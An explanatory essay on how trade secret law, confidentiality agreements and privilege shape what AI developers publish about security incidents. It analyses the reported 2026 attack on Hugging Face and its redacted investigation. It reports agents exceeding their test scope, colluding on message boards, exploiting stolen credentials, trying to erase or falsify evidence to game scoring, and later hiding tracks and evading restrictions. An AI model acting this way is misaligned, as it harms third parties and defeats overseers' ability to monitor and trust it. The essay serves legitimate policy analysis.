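# Intellectual property limits on what AI developers publish about security incidents

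## What is secret in an AI security incident, and who may reveal it

An AI security incident is an event in which someone compromises an AI developer's systems, models or data, or in which the developer's own models gain unauthorised access to other people's systems. Other developers want to know how it happened so that they can check their own defences, and customers and regulators have questions too. The developer usually knows the most about the incident but rarely publishes everything it knows. One reason is intellectual property, which includes patents, copyright and trade marks but here nearly always means trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Developers also sign confidentiality agreements (often called NDAs), contracts or clauses that forbid them to reveal specified information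 about suppliers, customers and partners.

An invented example shows where these limits fall. Suppose that a developer named Larkfield has investigated a break-in, and its engineers draft this public report:

1. An intruder entered our training cluster with a contractor's stolen password, then used a flaw in the software that schedules our jobs.
2. The intruder copied part of Finch-3, a model we have not announced.
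3. We had trained Finch-3 on 40,000 simulated network repairs, after two other methods failed.
4. The intruder also took 12,000 customer conversations and a set of medical textbooks that we use under licence.
5. The password belonged to an employee of Brill Labelling, which grades our models' answers.
6. The intruder got Finch-3 to help. The model wrote to itself: "The scheduler stores its tokens in plain text, so I can read them without asking."
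7. We have replaced the tokens, fixed the flaw and begun to check every job against a second list.

Larkfield's lawyers could object to every line. They could object to line 1 on security grounds, because other firms may run the same scheduler with the same flaw, though the line gives a rival nothing to sell. Line 2 reveals that Finch-3 exists, and line 3 reveals how Larkfield made it and which approaches failed. Trade secret law can protect all of that. For line 4, data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts what Larkfield may publish about its customers, and the textbook licence may forbid it to name the publisher or even mention the deal. Brill's contract probably has a confidentiality clause that covers line 5. Line 6 quotes a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers, and Larkfield may fear that a competitor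 could learn from it. Line 7 would show intruders which defences Larkfield now has. If Larkfield's lawyers ran the investigation in expectation of a lawsuit, legal privilege may also cover the documents behind the whole draft.

### The legal test

The main federal trade secret statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which Congress added to an older chapter of the criminal code. In the text that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) keeps online, section 1839 covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out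 by proper means. The federal Ninth Circuit appeals court's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, splits this into three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable measures, and value that comes from being secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, has almost the same three elements. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Directive excludes trivial information and the ordinary skills and experience that employees gain at work.

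Both tests measure secrecy by what people in the trade know, not by what the general public knows. Congress made this explicit in 2016, when it replaced "the public" in the American definition with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. So a training technique that every large developer already uses is not a secret, even if the public has never heard of it. The two failed methods in Larkfield's line 3 could well be secrets, since a competitor who learned of them would save money by not trying them.

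The definition of a trade secret covers many kinds of information at an AI company. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists algorithms, model weights (the numbers learned in training; anyone who copies them has the model), architecture, training data, system prompts, computing resources, research ideas, business strategy, knowledge of what does not work, and new uses of methods known from other industries. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a particular capability can qualify, if the developer treats it as secret and a leak would end its lead. American companies have made similarly broad claims before, over fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the algorithms that inform criminal sentences.

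Trade secrets need no registration, so no official reviews such a claim in advance. As Hattingh points out, often only a court case settles whether information qualifies. Until then, a company has an incentive to treat doubtful cases as secrets. In *Into Uncharted Waters*, a paper on trade secrets and AI policy, Kilic (2024) argues that claims have become easier to assert and harder to dispute, and that source code, training materials and data sets now get more protection than the public interest can justify. After a break-in, the "reasonable measures" requirement is the most open to challenge, because a theft raises the question of whether the owner's precautions were good enough.

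When an American company labels a redaction "IP", it is using a term that does not fit trade secrets equally well in every jurisdiction. Kilic explains that US law treats trade secrets as a form of intellectual property, while the EU grants no exclusive right in them and protects them through rules rooted in unfair competition. US law is not entirely consistent either, since Congress provided that the 2016 amendments should not count as intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal Acts. Under both systems the owner can easily lose the protection, which matters more for incident reports than the label does.

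### What publication destroys

Unlike a patent holder, the owner of a trade secret cannot publish it and still stop others from using it. Under both trade secret laws, the owner has a claim only against people who obtained the information improperly or broke a duty to keep it secret. A competitor may freely use the same information if it works it out independently or, in general, if it learns it by taking apart a product it lawfully owns. If Larkfield posts line 3 on its website, everyone who reads it there has obtained it properly, and Larkfield has nobody to sue. The European Union's legislators said they wanted fast court orders against leaks because the holder can never return to its earlier position after public disclosure.

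A trade secret survives disclosure under a duty of confidence, because the information stays out of general circulation. Employees, auditors and outside investigators can all learn it if they are bound to confidentiality. In an American trade secret prosecution, an owner does not waive protection by giving information to the government or the court. European courts can restrict sensitive documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. Members of the group must keep the information confidential even after the case ends. The Directive also does not override laws that require companies to give secrets to an authority, and the authority remains bound by its own duties of confidentiality.

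Larkfield could therefore, in principle, give lines 2 and 3 to a regulator and lose nothing, but it would first want to know what the regulator may pass on. The European Union preserved the rules under which public bodies release business information they hold, and Congress left the Freedom of Information Act unchanged, so the protection of a confidential report depends on which exemptions apply to it.

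The owner of a secret has the most freedom to reveal it. Larkfield may publish lines 2 and 3 if its managers think candour is worth more than their lead. A US state that wanted to force them to publish would have to address the constitutional protection of trade secrets as property. An employee who objects to the managers' silence has fewer options. Under section 1833 of the US Code, in the WIPO text, an individual is immune from liability under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings under seal and extends to contractors and consultants, but it does not cover telling a reporter.

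European law is looser on this point. EU courts must dismiss a claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest, or against someone exercising freedom of expression, including freedom of the press. Neither exception requires the recipient to keep the matter confidential. How far the exceptions apply in a case like Larkfield's is less clear. The intruder acted illegally, but publishing Finch-3's training method would do little to expose the intrusion.

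### Secrets that belong to someone else

Larkfield has less choice about lines 4 and 5, because some of the secrets in them belong to others. The European Union notes in the Directive's preamble that businesses also keep information about customers and suppliers as trade secrets. Brill may keep its client list and grading methods secret, and the textbook publisher may do the same with its prices. A training data licence, the contract that lets a developer train on someone else's material, often has confidential terms.

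These duties bind Larkfield even when its intentions are good. Under the American definition, a person misappropriates a trade secret by disclosing it without consent while knowing that it came with a duty of secrecy. Article 4 of the Directive expressly makes it unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. To publish, Larkfield needs the other party's consent or a law that requires or permits the disclosure.

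Contracts can also cover more than trade secret law does. Two companies may agree to keep information confidential, such as the fact that they work together, even if it would fail the statutory test for a trade secret, and the Directive does not affect contract law. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists contractual constraints, antitrust concerns and liability exposure as legal barriers to sharing information about security and safety. It proposes to address them with participation rules, reporting obligations and safe harbours, which legally protect companies that share in good faith.

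When several parties are involved, the public account tends to include only what all of them will accept. Brill might refuse consent because line 5 would expose its methods, or because it does not want its other clients to hear about the password. Larkfield may not be able to tell which reason is the real one, and a reader who sees only "a third-party vendor" in the published version cannot.

More parties have an interest in what is disclosed about an AI incident than about one in ordinary software. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from computer security, attribute this to training data. In conventional software, one can usually separate a system's design from the private data that passes through it. A trained model's behaviour depends on its training data, so explaining that behaviour may require facts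 about the data and whoever supplied it. They add that disclosing a training set may expose a developer to serious legal and ethical risks. This gives developers a reason to stay silent even when no supplier has asked them to, and that reason has more to do with lawsuits than with competition.

### What a rival could learn from a chain of thought

Line 6 quotes a single sentence of Finch-3's reasoning. The usual objection to publishing such text is that it could enable distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. *Mind the Gap*, a paper by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues with incident counts from June 2025, describes the basic procedure under the name of model stealing. Someone queries a model repeatedly, collects the answers into a data set, and trains a new model that behaves in much the same way. Bieringer and colleagues observe that practitioners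 seem not to distinguish this from copying the model file byte by byte, since the model is leaked in both cases.

Chains of thought can make better training data than answers alone. The answer to a hard network repair gives a competitor's model the fix, but the reasoning also shows which causes Finch-3 considered, in what order, and how it detected a mistake and backtracked. A model trained to reproduce that text can learn some of the method, and its developer avoids part of the cost that Larkfield paid to produce it.

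How much a publication reveals depends on the quantity and completeness of the material it includes. Distillation needs many examples, each full enough to pair a task with the reasoning that solved it. A few dozen sentences would hardly change a large model, so the risk of distillation is a strong reason to withhold thousands of whole transcripts but a weak reason to withhold a short quotation. A short quotation can still reveal other things, such as the name of an internal tool or a habit of reasoning that points to a training method. OpenAI allowed only thirty raw excerpts "for IP reasons" in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of how OpenAI's models came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face.

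Investigators need much the same material a competitor would want. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out how to record security incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools. The evidence they list includes the full message history, every token of reasoning, what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and which tools it used. Much of this evidence may disappear after the incident if nobody has saved it. They therefore separate the evidence a developer should log from the part it should disclose, but they leave open where to draw the line.

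They also describe how an attacker could exploit mandatory reporting by breaking into a company's system solely so that the resulting incident report reveals the company's secrets. Publishing only aggregate figures would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. A competitor who knew the rules could file carefully crafted reports of its own and combine them with the published totals to infer details of someone else's incident.

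### Withholding for other reasons

Intellectual property explains only some of the gaps in incident reports, and the other reasons need different remedies. Legislators already distinguish several of these reasons. Hattingh describes four state bills from September 2025, in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois, that would require large developers to publish safety protocols. The drafts allowed redactions for public safety, national security and cybersecurity as well as for trade secrets.

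Line 1 should be held back, at least for a time, because attackers could use it against anyone who still runs the flawed scheduler and hasn't patched it. Security researchers handle this risk with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits to publish so that there is time for a fix. Once the fix is out, there is less reason to withhold line 1, whereas line 3 stays valuable until competitors catch up. But many weaknesses in AI models have no reliable fix, as Bieringer and colleagues warn, and then there is no clear point at which to publish.

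Privacy protects the customers in line 4. Larkfield can often respect it by publishing the number and kind of conversations without their contents. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. In American law it generally covers the communication but not the underlying fact, so Larkfield could withhold an investigator's memo to its lawyers and still tell the public that a contractor lost a password. Lawyers may advise against saying even that, because an opponent could quote it in court.

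Embarrassment is not a legal ground for secrecy. A company that stored its tokens in plain text would prefer not to admit it, and sometimes it can stay silent because no one has asked. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on reports of flaws, notes that technical vulnerabilities may not be reported publicly and promptly because someone quietly fixes them or the attacker remains undetected.

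A company may also claim trade secrecy when its real concern is embarrassment. The preamble to the Directive gives some support for this, since it treats information as commercially valuable where disclosure would probably harm the holder by undermining its business or financial interests. But the value must come from secrecy, and a competitor cannot build anything with the news that Larkfield was careless, so the claim looks weak. Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction rests on a weak claim or a strong one, however, unless someone with authority can read the full text.

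### The cost to other defenders

Bieringer and colleagues argue that these protections hinder learning from incidents more in AI than in ordinary cybersecurity. The established public catalogues of software flaws cover publicly available software. Even when the code is proprietary, others can usually inspect the faulty part and confirm the problem. Attacks on AI systems work through data, and their effect depends on the model. Companies commonly keep both confidential, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce an incident or verify that it happened as described.

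The main workaround is to publish the mechanism without the original materials. The developer identifies the root cause and demonstrates it on a second, public model with independent data. For example, if a particular string makes a commercial language model repeat sensitive training data, the developer can show the same effect on a public model, and other companies can then test their own models. This method fails if the developer has misidentified the cause, which may be hard or impossible to establish in AI systems.

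If only the model is secret, the developer could train a substitute that reproduces the faulty behaviour, though the substitute might also leak what the developer wanted to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could in theory show that a hidden model misbehaved, but Bieringer and colleagues consider that field to be at an early stage. For secret data, they suggest using synthetic substitutes or releasing a subset, but they knew of no work that had applied such methods to reproducing AI security incidents.

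All this establishes a technical difficulty, but it is weaker evidence of how many incidents go unreported because of that difficulty. *Mind the Gap* is a position paper. Pustozerova and colleagues state that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, but their two comparisons are with other fields and don't measure what AI companies do. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, such concerns have hampered verification. European aviation rules, by contrast, combine compulsory reporting with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of those who report.

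In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Hall and colleagues use this principle to argue against "security by obscurity", the practice in computer security of protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works. They concede that hiding a well-built system may slow an attacker, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates a false sense of safety and keeps away the outsiders who would have found the faults. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* adds that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the published attack, so keeping quiet about it does not stop the next intruder from finding it.

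The argument is strongest for lines 1 and 7 of Larkfield's draft, once others have had time to patch. If the new check on jobs works only while nobody knows about it, Larkfield has a security problem that redaction will not solve. The argument is much weaker for line 3, because Larkfield hides its training method to stay ahead of competitors, and a method can be worth copying however well the company defends its network. Hall and colleagues note that industry has long invoked intellectual property against openness in security too. But they do not claim that every detail of a system should be public, and their principle leaves room to choose what to disclose and to whom.

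## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what was redacted as intellectual property

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives a model a piece of software with a known flaw, which the model must use to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. By 8 July they were leaving messages for one another in an internal software store. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets for other AI developers.

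The attack on Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where their activity continued until 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

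### From the first notice to the reports of 26 August

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its production systems, and it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They compared information with Hugging Face and concluded that both companies were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

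That notice left much unexplained, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour, a question raised in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published on 24 July. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, but gave no date. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences.

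OpenAI released more information in stages. It posted an update on 28 July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August, and published its technical report on 26 August with a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published its own study the same day, written with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. By then the known scale of the event had changed a great deal. When members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, they were still asking about a single "AI agent".

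### The terms of the outside investigation

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher carried out the study. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits, the last on 15 and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, which it estimated were worth about $400,000, because the team relied on those models to do most of the reading.

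The agreement set a period, 26 June to 13 July, and seven questions for the investigators: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. Six questions resembled ones in a template METR had published earlier for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the one about the test. The agreement left out three topics from the template: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The two sides also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies.

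Within those limits, the team worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, plus a copy of the main message board. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. It also could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to request data and wait for OpenAI to supply it.

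The early batches contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the team drew random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team traced only three of these to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search that the team could understand and check. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to agents in the new set.

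On 3 August, METR offered to finish with the data it had, provided that it could describe the limitations. OpenAI accepted because assembling the full set would take substantial time. If the work had ended after the second visit, METR would have published a report based on about a third of the evidence, and no redaction would have shown that the rest was missing. OpenAI later changed course, for which it deserves some credit.

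Working on OpenAI's premises also made it harder for the investigators to check their text. The arrangement helps the owner protect trade secrets, since the material stays in the building and visitors publish only what the owner has reviewed. But the investigators kept revising after they left, when they could no longer consult the material. METR admits that it lost track of which agent had produced a quoted line of reasoning. It also could not confirm whether an agent had carried out a plan to sacrifice its own task for the group.

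METR could publish a high-level description of the engagement's scope and terms, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. This right was much broader than trade secret protection, because OpenAI did not have to show that a fact had commercial value or that a rival could use it. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers about it. OpenAI sent redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August. It also commented on the drafts more generally, and METR changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

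### What the redaction statement covers

METR prints a redaction statement on the first page. This is an outside investigator's published statement on whether the redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. METR states that, apart from removals that the text points out, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". It gives a similar assurance for one group of the removals that the text points out, but not for the others.

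The statement carries some weight because METR could have written a different one. Under the terms as METR describes them, if OpenAI had insisted on deleting an important fact and refused any wording that would alert readers to the gap, METR would have said in the statement that something important was missing. A developer that wants a statement without that warning therefore has a reason to accept an honest description of each gap, even while it keeps the underlying fact secret.

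The statement covers only METR's conclusions, which answer seven questions about eighteen days. OpenAI could silently delete a fact about its training methods that would be very useful to another developer, and the statement would remain true as long as the fact made no difference to any of the seven answers. The statement doesn't cover material that METR never received, either. OpenAI assured the team that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign of redaction, but it had no independent way to confirm this. Readers also have to trust METR's judgement of what counts as important.

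### The redactions marked as intellectual property

METR attributes the following gaps to intellectual property, or "IP":

| Missing material | What readers get instead |
|---|---|
| Raw chain-of-thought excerpts beyond the first thirty | Paraphrases |
| A quantity concerning the transcripts, apparently their length | "Extremely long" |
| Figures on the size of the test runs and the agents' budgets | At least tens of thousands of agents, with "varying budgets" |
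| Part of an agent's name | The tag "[big]" |
| Small parts of the agents' messages | Tags such as "[large budget]", or an ellipsis |
| Context on how OpenAI trained and used the research model | A few sentences on what kind of model it was not |
| How often the agents' environments restarted, how the restarts worked, and how agents studied them | A graph of their timing, with counts that METR may have rounded |
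| How METR corrected its timestamps for restarts | A note that it did so |
| How METR estimated the length of restarts, and why its first estimate of lost activity was too high | Both the first estimate and a lower one |

The cap on raw excerpts limits the evidence most readers would want to see. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts. The public version quotes thirty and paraphrases others in curly braces, with angle brackets where METR was unsure what the agent meant. The agents wrote in a clipped shorthand, so paraphrasing them requires a good deal of interpretation. In one excerpt quoted raw, an agent notes that the attack is out of scope, then reasons, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A paraphrase could easily have made this sound softer or harsher.

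In one case, readers can compare METR's paraphrase with what appears to be the original, because OpenAI printed the raw text in its own summary. An agent is considering whether to help another agent with its task. In METR's paraphrase, the agent reasons that helping "might free other agents' time", so that they could find a generally useful approach. The raw text reads: "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." On a natural reading, the agent expects the group to find something if one of its members can spare the time, which differs slightly from the paraphrase. The paraphrase also omits the word "collective", although METR elsewhere treats the agents' loyalty to a collective as a major finding. METR had the full transcript and may well have read the line correctly. But it was answering a question about how the agents reasoned, and readers who have only the paraphrase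 can't tell that the line could be read another way.

In at least one case, METR published neither the original wording nor a paraphrase. After an agent found a better way to falsify the record of its own actions, it considered whether the trick could fool the test's scoring system. METR had not chosen that passage as one of its thirty and was too uncertain about its meaning to paraphrase it, so it reported only that the agent seemed unsure.

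The case for the cap looks weak. OpenAI chose to include about fifteen raw excerpts in its summary, so it did not regard raw reasoning as secret in itself. Seventy more short quotations would have added little to the risk of distillation. Some of the excerpts may have contained a budget figure or the name of an internal tool, but OpenAI could have masked those words, as it did in the agents' messages, instead of limiting the number of excerpts regardless of what they revealed.

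The budget figures are a more plausible trade secret. The tag "[big]" replaces the second part of the name of an agent called PHASEONE[big], which coordinated hundreds of others. METR says this agent had a much larger remaining budget than its predecessor, and it describes another agent with the same tag, EARLY[big], as having a very large budget. The hidden part is therefore probably a number related to the budget. A competitor could combine such numbers with the length of the transcripts and the number of agents to work out how much computing OpenAI uses for a test and how long its models can usefully keep working.

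Defenders would like those numbers too. A company preparing for a similar attack needs to know whether a criminal group could afford one, and a developer might want to monitor an agent more closely once its budget passes a certain size. OpenAI's technical report offers a partial substitute, a chart of how often agents joined the message board at different levels of reasoning effort. It reports that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. This tells other developers the direction of the effect, which is probably more useful to them than its exact size.

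Several redactions concern restarts of the isolated environments in which the agents worked. These environments sometimes crashed and restarted, which wiped the recent part of an agent's transcript and reset its memory to an earlier state. The agents studied the restarts as a possible way to erase evidence of cheating. METR does not explain why details of the restarts are intellectual property, but they might reveal how OpenAI runs its computing at scale. METR judged that the details OpenAI removed from the account of the agents' project were not material to understanding the incident, and this seems reasonable for that part of the incident.

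The restarts also affect how much readers can rely on METR's data, and the redactions do more harm here. METR first calculated that restarts had made it lose 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the message board. It then lowered this to 3–4% of their activity, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers cannot check the correction. METR also warns that it may have rounded the counts in its graph of when restarts occurred, in a way it deliberately does not describe. A scientific journal would be unlikely to accept either an unexplained correction or possible rounding by an undisclosed method.

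METR had other evidence, which reduces the effect of the redaction. Its message-tracing test gave a consistent result, indicating that its transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. METR also checked its reconstructed timestamps against about 139,000 known times and found a median error of around 12 seconds. That check works best where there are many known times, and METR concedes that some estimates elsewhere could be hours off.

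The most important redaction concerns the research model. METR says that OpenAI did not intend the model for production, that it was not a "helpful-only" model (one trained without the usual refusals), and that OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. According to a bracketed note, OpenAI redacted some context about how it trained and used the model. That context would be the first place to look for the reason hundreds of agents joined an attack on a company that had nothing to do with their tasks. One researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour. The team could not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope.

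OpenAI revealed more about this subject in its own technical report than METR could. OpenAI says it trained the model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. It also describes how training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and how the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run. This may or may not be the context that OpenAI removed from METR's text. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what caused the incident. OpenAI's claim to trade secrecy is also strongest here, because training methods are what competitors would most like to copy.

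### Names, legal advice and a missing prompt

OpenAI and METR also left out some details for reasons other than intellectual property. METR lists some of the keywords that OpenAI used to select the first transcripts, but omits the rest because they mention outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. Elsewhere, METR uses brackets to hide the names of a software repository host, a cloud computing service and a Hugging Face account. It gives no separate reason for these redactions, though the same one would fit.

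OpenAI's technical report likewise refers to "Organization 1", a company whose storage service the agents used through a customer's leaked credentials. OpenAI does not say why it withholds the name. The reason could be a confidentiality agreement, a request from the company or courtesy. The report names other companies, including JFrog, which makes the software store, and Modal, a cloud provider with a customer the agents had hacked. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the account with the leaked credentials, so its other customers probably lose little by not knowing the name.

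Few of the gaps in OpenAI's account are there for security reasons. OpenAI describes the software flaws that the agents exploited in enough detail for specialists to follow each step. It had already reported the flaws in its software store to JFrog and helped test the patches.

Legal advice may have influenced the omissions, although OpenAI does not cite it as the reason for any of them. OpenAI says that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement that companies often use to bring an investigation under legal privilege. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because on 4 August a group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion.

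The best-known omission is the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents. Neither report reproduces it, and no reason has been stated. OpenAI did not answer when Forlini asked about it for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Under the instructions, as METR summarises them, an agent had to use only the intended flaw and would fail if it used any other approach. The exact wording would help readers decide whether the agents broke a plain rule or exploited a vague one. Forlini notes that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use as they are or adapt. OpenAI would have had no secret to protect if it used a standard prompt, and if it adapted one, other developers would want to know what it changed so that they could avoid the same mistake.

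Hugging Face had published its post-mortem on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from its systems in slightly fewer pages. OpenAI's 37-page report is almost entirely prose and leaves out the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat, though the summary published the same day quotes some. The contrast partly reflects the two companies' attitudes, but they were also in different positions. Hugging Face was describing an attack on its own servers from evidence it had collected. It had no training method to protect, and as the victim it had less reason to fear that lawyers would use the details against it.

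### The demand for the logs

On 10 August Representative Casar (2026) and 28 other members of Congress asked OpenAI to release the logs of the incident to the public. They also sent 23 numbered questions. In one, they requested the task prompt, the scoring incentives, and either the agents' reasoning traces or a detailed description of what the traces showed.

OpenAI replied on 31 August. It referred the members to its Black Hat talk, its summary, the study by METR and Redwood, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described its work on automated shutdown and declined to hand over the logs.

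Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" on 2 September and listed what was still missing. OpenAI had not said how often its models had obtained unauthorised internet access. It mentioned earlier activity in May and June in a footnote to its reply, but gave no count. It also had not said how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, or whether it had informed law enforcement. Both reports described the prompt and the scoring incentives without releasing them. Casar does not mention OpenAI claiming that these facts were trade secrets, and such a claim would be hard to defend for most of them, since a competitor could not use them.

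OpenAI would have good grounds for refusing to publish the logs in full, whatever its actual reasons were. METR describes most of the transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), so a full release would carry a serious risk of distillation. It would probably also expose working attack methods, stolen credentials and private data taken from Hugging Face.

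As long as the logs stay closed, nobody outside can repeat METR's analysis, and METR had serious doubts about parts of it. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A second team using another company's model might reach different conclusions. OpenAI could make a second analysis possible without publishing anything, by giving more researchers the access that METR had.

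Rep. Greg Casar had also written to Anthropic about separate incidents, and the company did not release its logs either, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

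### Were the terms of access fair?

Casar also objected to the outside study, arguing in the letter that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. Casar added that the agreed dates had prevented the investigators from examining the message boards that began in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and had supplied data on only one week.

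METR's account largely supports this. The agreed period was longer than a week, but virtually all of the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and the team saw only one from before 6 July. OpenAI said it had erased the earlier message board when it rebuilt the software store that day. Yet OpenAI's technical report states that the company preserved the old system's storage, and it quotes a message that an agent left on 12 May, so at least some of the earlier material evidently survived. Casar also complained that the investigators did not have all of the models' output. That complaint is weaker for the week they did study, because their coverage of it was nearly complete.

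METR calls OpenAI "very forthcoming" and says the investigation sets "a strong precedent" for future ones. OpenAI let outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way, and invited them back twice when they found gaps, though it had no obligation to METR to do either. OpenAI presents the attack mainly as a search for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the agents could already produce the flags and were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Without access to the raw reasoning, outsiders would have had little basis for correcting OpenAI's version.

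METR says in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from sharing information voluntarily. During the work, its staff were conscious that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and handling the redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

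That admission weakens the redaction statement somewhat, since deciding whether a deleted fact was "important" is that kind of judgement call. There is no sign that METR gave way on anything major, and much of what it published was embarrassing for OpenAI. But readers cannot tell which calls METR would have made differently if OpenAI did not decide whether to invite it back. The problem would remain even if every redaction were justified, because OpenAI controls access. Blumenthal wants mandatory independent audits for this reason, and his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require them.

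The precedent also relies on models that reason in readable text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and acknowledged that it was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. Blumenthal reports that safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, warned that technical changes in Astra could make similar investigations harder. Outsiders might then be unable to learn why the agents acted as they did, even if a developer gave them full access and redacted nothing.

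### Messages that OpenAI could not redact

Within two weeks of the reports, outside researchers had found evidence without OpenAI's help. They discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Blumenthal, the agents had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers believe some of the agents tried to impersonate the site's administrators, shared ways around their restrictions, and used anonymity tools to hide their tracks. They also suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June and took steps to cut off access.

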